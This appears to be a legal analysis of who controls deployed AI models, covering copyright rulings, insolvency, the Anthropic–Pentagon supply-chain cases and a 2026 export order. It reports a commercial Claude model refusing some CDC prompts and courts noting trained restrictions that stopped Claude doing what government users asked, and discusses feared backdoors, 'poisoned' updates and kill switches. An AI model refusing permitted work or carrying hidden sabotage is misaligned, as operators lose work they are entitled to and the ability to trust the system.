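Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a judge can impound allegedly infringing copies during a lawsuit and order their destruction in the final judgment. The power also covers articles that someone could use to make more infringing copies, such as printing plates. A publisher could argue that a model that recites its books on request is such an article, even if the weights are not a copy. The procedural rules for injunctions now apply to impoundment, so the developer would normally have a chance to respond before the court impounds anything.

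The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models when it sued in 2023. No US court appears to have impounded or destroyed a large language model under section 503. A developer can avoid these remedies by showing that its use was fair. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), a federal appeals court has rejected that defence for ROSS, a legal search tool trained on a competitor's material. The court expressly left the generative AI cases open, and the case against OpenAI is still pending.

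In England, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that Stability was unlawfully importing and distributing the finished model, which Getty called an "infringing copy" of its photographs.

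In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy (Smith, 2025). The judge accepted that an electronic file could be one, but only if it had contained a copy at some point. She compared the model with a memory chip in an earlier case, which was an infringing copy only while it held copied material. Both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store the photographs, and the judge held that the use of copies during training made no difference.

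She also said that, if she was wrong, people in the UK who downloaded the weights would have imported them, but people who used the hosted version would not have, because it ran on servers abroad and never sent them the model. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the same distinction to apply if Getty wins on appeal, which would leave Stability free to offer the hosted version.

A week after the English ruling, a Munich court decided that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had used simple prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across the model's parameters. The model could produce them in recognisable form, so it contained a reproduction under German copyright law.

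The facts explain part of the difference. The parties in the English case agreed that the weights stored no photographs, while the Munich court found that the weights stored particular lyrics. But the courts also used different tests. The Munich court asked whether people could get the work back out of the model, so a photographer who extracted a recognisable picture from an image generator could make the same argument there.

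According to HLC, the Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. Bar and Bench reports that the court refused OpenAI's request for six months to comply because OpenAI had known about the risk of memorisation since at least 2021. The court accepted that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that OpenAI might have to filter the model's answers, buy licences or retrain future versions. Filters alone would leave the lyrics in the weights, so OpenAI might also have to move the models to servers outside Germany.

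German law also lets copyright owners demand the destruction of unlawful copies, unless that would be disproportionate. GEMA asked for an injunction, information and damages, so the court did not have to decide whether destroying a whole model over a few songs would be proportionate.

The same Munich court ruled against Suno, a US developer of a music generator, in July 2026. According to the court's statement, reproduced by DATEV, two of Suno's models contained well-known songs, and Suno had stored those models on servers in Germany. Neither Munich ruling is final. OpenAI has appealed, arguing that its models learn statistical patterns and do not store copies that anyone can simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026).

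Getty also has permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the hearing would take place in 2026. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled by early December. If it sides with Getty, it could be unlawful for developers to distribute some open weights in the UK.

Copyright owners may also struggle to get an order quickly. Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to restrain OpenAI while the court considered a claim by the Indian news agency ANI.

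### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

In the New York Times copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The newspaper and other publishers argued that users' deleted conversations might contain evidence of infringement. OpenAI objected that the order would force it to break its promise to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The district judge upheld the order in June.

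ChatGPT users were not parties to the case, and the magistrate judge denied one user's request to intervene. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers who used ChatGPT Enterprise or had a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their requests. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended in September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case.

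OpenAI had custody of the logs throughout but could not lawfully delete them. A court could likewise order a developer to keep an old version of a model's weights as evidence. The developer could still stop running that version, so the order would not help an operator who relied on it.

### When a developer becomes insolvent

If a developer files for bankruptcy in the US, its weights become part of the bankruptcy estate, the pool of property available to repay creditors. The developer's managers usually stay in control if the company is reorganising, but if it is closing down, a trustee takes over and sells its property. Creditors generally cannot seize the weights in the meantime. Even a cloud host that is owed money and has the only running copy on its servers would need the court's permission to keep or sell it. The court can let the managers or trustee sell the weights to a new owner,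 who may want a different usage policy.

The managers or trustee can also reject contracts that both sides are still performing. The customer can then claim damages, but it may receive only a fraction of what it is owed. In 1985, a federal appeals court held that such a rejection could end a company's right to use technology it had licensed from a bankrupt supplier. Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

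Under that section, a licensee can keep its existing rights to the supplier's intellectual property for the rest of the contract if it keeps paying royalties. The section covers trade secrets as well as copyrighted works, so it would probably cover secret model weights even if a court decided that copyright did not protect them. If the contract entitles the licensee to a copy from the developer or an escrow agent, the trustee must respect that right.

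Section 365(n) does not make the developer provide updates, technical support or servers. A bank that already had the weights on its own machines could keep using them, but one that reached the model over the internet might have bought only a service and so have no licence to keep. Even if a court found that its contract included a licence, the bank would have the right to use a model it did not possess, and would still need someone to pay for inference.

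In late 2024, Embodied ran out of money and warned owners of Moxie, its talking robot for children, that the robots would stop working because they depended on the company's cloud service. Embodied later released software that let owners run the robots from their own computers.

The hospital group would be in a different position if Anthropic became insolvent, because AWS runs the copy of Claude on Bedrock. If AWS's agreement with Anthropic includes a licence to the weights, AWS could try to keep its rights under section 365(n) and continue the service, but the hospital group could not make that choice for AWS. English law has no direct equivalent, so customers of a British developer would depend more on their contracts and on whoever bought the business.

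A cloud host can become insolvent too. The developer would still own the weights on the host's servers, but the host's administrators would control the building. When the British data-centre company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked customers for nearly £1 million to keep the sites running. They warned that customers who wanted their data back might have to wait up to 16 weeks.

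## The Pentagon dispute and two courts' findings on control after deployment

In 2026, two US courts considered how much control Anthropic kept over a model it had already delivered to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. A court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different statute.

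### From a contract clause to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a weapon by itself.

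According to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate weapons on its own, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

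Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he did not, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors, or it might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

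Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

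Some agencies stopped using Claude almost immediately. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service that day, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, presumably because contractors had built Claude into other systems. The Pentagon could stop any copy of Claude it held at any time, but it needed a replacement first.

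### The two designations

On 4 March, Anthropic received notices under two statutes. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared attacks on defence networks through the global market for information technology. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from certain sensitive national-security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage them, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" them.

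The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts. The statute defines risk more widely, as the D.C. Circuit sets out in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the Washington ruling. The risk can come from "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The person must do this in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works.

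Under both statutes, the Pentagon must find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Under § 4713, it must also notify the supplier and allow a response before deciding, unless an urgent security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth invoked that exception. According to a brief by Anthropic (2026), one determination dated 3 March did not reach the company until 19 March.

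Both statutes let the Pentagon stop buying Claude and keep it out of contractors' work. Neither lets the government take the weights or order a developer to retrain its model, so neither gives the Pentagon a version of Claude that will do what Anthropic forbids.

The § 3252 designation was also much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to the legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It said they could even use generally licensed Claude to write software for a national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

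Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under § 4713. It filed both cases on 9 March.

### What Anthropic could do to an installed model

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt someone had crossed its red lines. He warned that the military would then depend on a "black box" under a hostile company's control, perhaps with hidden backdoors. In a declaration on 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

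Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector business. They said that Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and then has no further access to that copy. An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down, or see what the Pentagon's staff type. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block anything.

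Anthropic also cannot send the Pentagon a small update. It has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud companies first test the new model with prompts that imitate its intended uses. Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's questions and requests but does not run or supervise the tests.

Anthropic could therefore enforce the usage policy only as a contract. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. If an officer had skipped the call, Anthropic would have had no direct way to notice.

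Anthropic's employees had an interest in saying this, but the Pentagon, which had access to the systems and could have contradicted them, offered no evidence that they were wrong. In his second declaration, a week after his first, Michael no longer mentioned a shutdown and discussed only the risk in model updates. The government later told the San Francisco court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

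These findings apply to Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic's commercial models have safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025, a commercial Claude model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

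### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacking. In her view, Anthropic was not an "adversary" that might subvert a system just because it had openly stated its conditions and argued for them over months of polite emails. By then, the Pentagon was arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" future model. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and that the Pentagon tested every new Claude model and decided when to install it. The government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

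The Pentagon's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular, which it based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that "we are very close here" on a contract. Within weeks, government agencies were also seeking access to Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin did not think officials would do either if they feared sabotage.

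She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, had written this one. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had seriously considered a milder measure. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

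The victory did not entitle Anthropic to remain the Pentagon's supplier. Lin said the Pentagon could choose another company and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. His objection has some force. A commander whose system refuses an order has the same problem whether the cause is sabotage or an openly stated policy, and testers cannot try every situation in advance. But § 3252 is about adversaries, so Lin had to ask whether Anthropic was likely to subvert the system, and the Pentagon had very little evidence of that.

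### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion therefore stayed in force while Lin's injunction blocked the other measures.

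At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's side that, even leaving aside a real-time kill switch, the Pentagon would still be worried because "the model is unpredictable." The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main problem was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

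On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas's opinion starts from the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. Some are specific, such as refusing to help make biological or nuclear weapons. Others come from training Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of general principles that includes respect for privacy. Katsas noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

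The court then had to decide whether this training counts as manipulation. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's later petition, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that definition, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design in a way that affects its function. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions". He thought the motive made no difference under § 4713, and that manipulation in this sense was a "certainty" as well as a risk.

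In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when the military needed it.

This argument works best for future models. Anthropic could not add a restriction to a copy it had already delivered, so it could introduce a new refusal only in a replacement. As Lin stressed, the Pentagon could test the replacement and decline to install it, but it would then have to keep an older model or change supplier. Katsas did not need to find that Anthropic was planning such a change, because the statute covers a risk that someone "may" manipulate a product.

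The majority also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude. Anthropic complained that the designation had labeled it a security threat, but the judges doubted that the company had suffered much, because its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion.

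### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing, Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", Courthouse News reported. Her dissent focuses on the words around "manipulate". When a statute lists specific acts and ends with a general phrase, courts often read that phrase as covering only acts of the same kind. In this statute, "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so Henderson would limit it to subversive or deceptive conduct. Under that reading, it would not cover a company openly building safety restrictions into its product.

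She also warned that, under the majority's reading, other contractors that enforce lawful restrictions in good faith must give in to the secretary's demands or risk being designated national-security threats. She did not believe Congress had intended that when it passed a law aimed at threats such as foreign sabotage.

The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" and could have written "adversary", as it had in § 3252, and that "manipulate", which appears twice in the definition, often has no sinister meaning. But every software company arranges how its product works, so the majority's definition excludes almost nobody. The real limits would then be the requirements that the action be necessary and that no milder alternative exist, and judges rarely second-guess the Pentagon on either.

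The *National Law Review* article gives the example of an online software supplier that can cut off customers who do not pay. An official might designate such a supplier a supply-chain risk because it could "deny" the government access. The standard contracts of AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI all contain similar cutoff rights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has far more power to interrupt the Pentagon's work than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, and would be at least as exposed to a § 4713 designation.

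Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements about the law describe different threats. That criticism will persuade judges who give weight to legislative history, but many judges now rely on the text alone.

### How far the rulings conflict

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
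|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| General phrase in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Hostile or covert conduct required | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Hearing the company first | Necessary, because nothing was urgent | Unnecessary, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly |
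| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The two courts do not disagree about what the statutes mean. Katsas wrote that § 3252 requires a bad motive, that § 4713 does not, and that Lin had reasonably found none. A company can therefore be a supply-chain risk under § 4713 but not under § 3252.

The two courts' findings on the technology are mostly compatible. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy on a model once it was installed, and Katsas found that Anthropic could train restrictions into a model before delivering it. Either finding alone gives a misleading picture of Anthropic's control.

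The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government would not have taken these measures without Anthropic's public statements. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, noting that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company published articles supporting limits on AI. Lin had used the continued negotiations as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Her case also covered the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which used more openly hostile language, but the officials, dates and most of the facts were the same in both cases.

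The judges also differed over an incident during a military operation abroad, which media reports in Anthropic's court filings identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in the operation. Lin noted that nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop it and that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that he had no objection. Katsas described a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The incident provides almost no evidence of the plan to sabotage that Lin was looking for. It is better evidence of uncertainty, although the Pentagon could have reduced it by accepting Amodei's assurance.

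On due process, Lin held that the Pentagon should have heard Anthropic before acting, because the company could have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to installed models. The D.C. Circuit considered a later hearing sufficient. Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as saying that an earlier one "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That is probably true, since Hegseth had already announced the decision as final, but the same reasoning would excuse any official who made up his mind before hearing from the affected party.

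Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, so only the Supreme Court could settle the constitutional questions for both.

### Three kinds of developer control

Much of the confusion in the dispute came from treating as one the three powers a developer may have: shutting off a model while it is in use, setting its behaviour in training, and withholding the next version.

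A *live off switch* lets the developer stop a running copy, or cut off one customer, within minutes. Anthropic had no such switch at the Pentagon. The Pentagon, its contractors or their cloud hosts had that control, depending on who ran the servers.

*Behaviour fixed in training* works without a connection to the developer. If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse a task, a copy on an isolated military network will tend to refuse it too, without Anthropic knowing that anyone asked. Because the refusal is trained into the model, Anthropic cannot switch it on for one operation and off for the next, or quickly remove it if it turns out to be a mistake, which makes training a clumsy way to control a customer. Training is also imprecise, so a model may refuse things its developer meant to allow. The operator can test for refusals, but may discover some only when it needs an answer.

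*Withholding the next version* leaves the installed model working, but over months the customer falls behind as rivals and adversaries obtain better models. A developer can also offer a new version with restrictions the old one lacked, so that the customer must choose between them. This is what the government meant when it warned about new red lines.

The government's interest in Mythos suggests how much the newest model can matter to a customer. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, about five weeks after Trump's ban. Lin cites news reports indicating that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it around mid-April. Her injunction allowed agencies to use Anthropic's products again, but nothing required them to ask for a new one. There is no sign that Anthropic threatened to withhold Mythos. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors", and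 an operator with several good suppliers is less vulnerable to losing any one of them.

These fears therefore call for different remedies. Keeping a local copy protects an operator against a live off switch, but not against refusals already in the model. Testing finds some refusals, and a second supplier helps with both refusals and a withheld version. Excluding Anthropic removes all three kinds of control, but the operator loses Claude.

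The hospital group that uses Claude on Bedrock would be subject to all three powers, which are split between two companies. AWS can switch off the running service. Anthropic decides what Claude learns to refuse and whether AWS gets the next version.

### The cases in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also objects to the lack of a hearing before the designation and to the finding that the Pentagon did not retaliate.

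Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, as did other former officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a definition that could cover most software suppliers.

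Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts grant very few rehearing requests. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. If it agrees to rehear the case, the September judgment will normally lapse, but the Pentagon's exclusion will continue unless the court suspends it.

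In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After the August decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again. An appeal of the August decision would matter more, because a final judgment usually replaces a preliminary injunction and makes an appeal of the injunction moot.

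For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Other agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can use it in work for other customers. The limit is harder to apply when the same software serves both, such as a contractor's accounting system that runs on Claude and also handles the Pentagon's invoices. The federal contract clause forbids using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract", and the *National Law Review* article predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic entirely because they cannot tell which uses the clause covers.

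## The June 2026 order that took two models offline worldwide

On 12 June 2026, while the Pentagon cases were still before the courts, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before it could give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two of its newest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had to shut down both models for every customer worldwide. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

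### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable has much stronger safeguards. These include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Anyone could use Fable, but Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending computer systems.

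Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern. The company disabled both models that night and left its other models running.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that intense daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos again. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic promised to restore Fable on the AWS, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

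For most of this time, fewer people had access than the law allowed.

| From | Who could have access without a licence | Which customers had access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | Fable: the public. Mythos: Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | US citizens and permanent residents in the US | None |
| 26 June | The same people and, for Mythos, the listed organisations with their foreign staff | Listed organisations, for Mythos only |
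| 30 June | Anyone | Fable: the public, from 1 July. Mythos: a set of US organisations |

### The licence requirement

The Export Administration Regulations govern what goods and information US companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the US counts as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats the design as sent to India.

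BIS usually imposes new controls through published rules, but it can instead send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence, effective immediately. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. On 15 June, Rozenshtein inferred that Anthropic had received one. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, confirming the inference, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

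Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign country, or to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to apply through BIS's ordinary online portal, and that the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it. This procedure is much better suited to shipping machine parts to one buyer than to running a service with millions of users.

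Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the 2018 act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

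Neither ground fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, but the order applied equally to users in Canada and Japan. Lutnick also identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible. The 2018 act requires an interagency and public-notice process before the government identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed that process (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

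Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered that question at a House hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). This is a reasonable defence of the military-intelligence ground but a weak defence of the emerging-technology ground, because the emerging-technology section itself includes the process the lawmakers asked about.

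### Whether using a model is an export

Even if the government may control these models, it still has to show that a person who types a question into Fable has received an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the answers and access to the running model.

Export law covers a model's weights most clearly. If Anthropic sent a copy of the weights to a laboratory in Toronto, it would be exporting the technology itself. But when someone in Toronto asks Fable to fix a program, the weights stay on the server. A control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein points out that those employees could include the researchers best placed to repair the flaw that worried the government.

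The models' answers are a less certain case. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such software might qualify, and the user would clearly have received it. However, most answers do not involve controlled items, and Lutnick's letter named the two models without mentioning kinds of answer. This theory would therefore justify a complete ban on foreign use only if Fable's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers.

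The access theory is the broadest and the hardest to defend. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code behind it. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release its technology, and that potential access is not a release.

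The government's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign user could extract part of the technology this way without access to the weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories use distillation to copy its models' abilities. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can laboriously work back from a finished program to something like its source code, but the deemed-export rule does not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

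The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exception for widely disseminated software. But if using Fable online does not transfer the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it, however many people use it. A lawyer could still raise the exception as a fallback in case a court decided that use does transfer the model.

The government had a plausible case for controlling who could handle the weights but a weak one for controlling who could ask Fable questions, and the second restriction had by far the larger effect. Anthropic obeyed without challenging the order in court. A company facing criminal penalties has strong reasons to do the same, even if it expects to win.

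### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS power over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences and impose penalties for remote access to controlled items. The Senate version, *S. 3519* (2025), went to the Banking Committee in December 2025. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) said when announcing it that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access.

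The bill had not become law by mid-November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had asked Congress to pass it, apparently because the agency thought it needed the new power. That request counts against the government's position on Fable, but not decisively, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have, and courts give limited weight to bills that have not passed.

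BIS has since acted without the bill, releasing a rule on 15 November 2026 that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Its licence requirements apply to the hardware, so the rule does not decide whether using a model is an export. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence may also be needed when a data centre's chips train or supply models for companies in the restricted countries.

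Congress may soon pass its own limits on remote use of chips in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Those limits also concern hardware, so they would leave the legal question about Fable open.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for developers of those models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). A developer that joined could give the government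 access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause in the order saying that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. White House officials had argued over the wording, and one wanted to prohibit such licensing.

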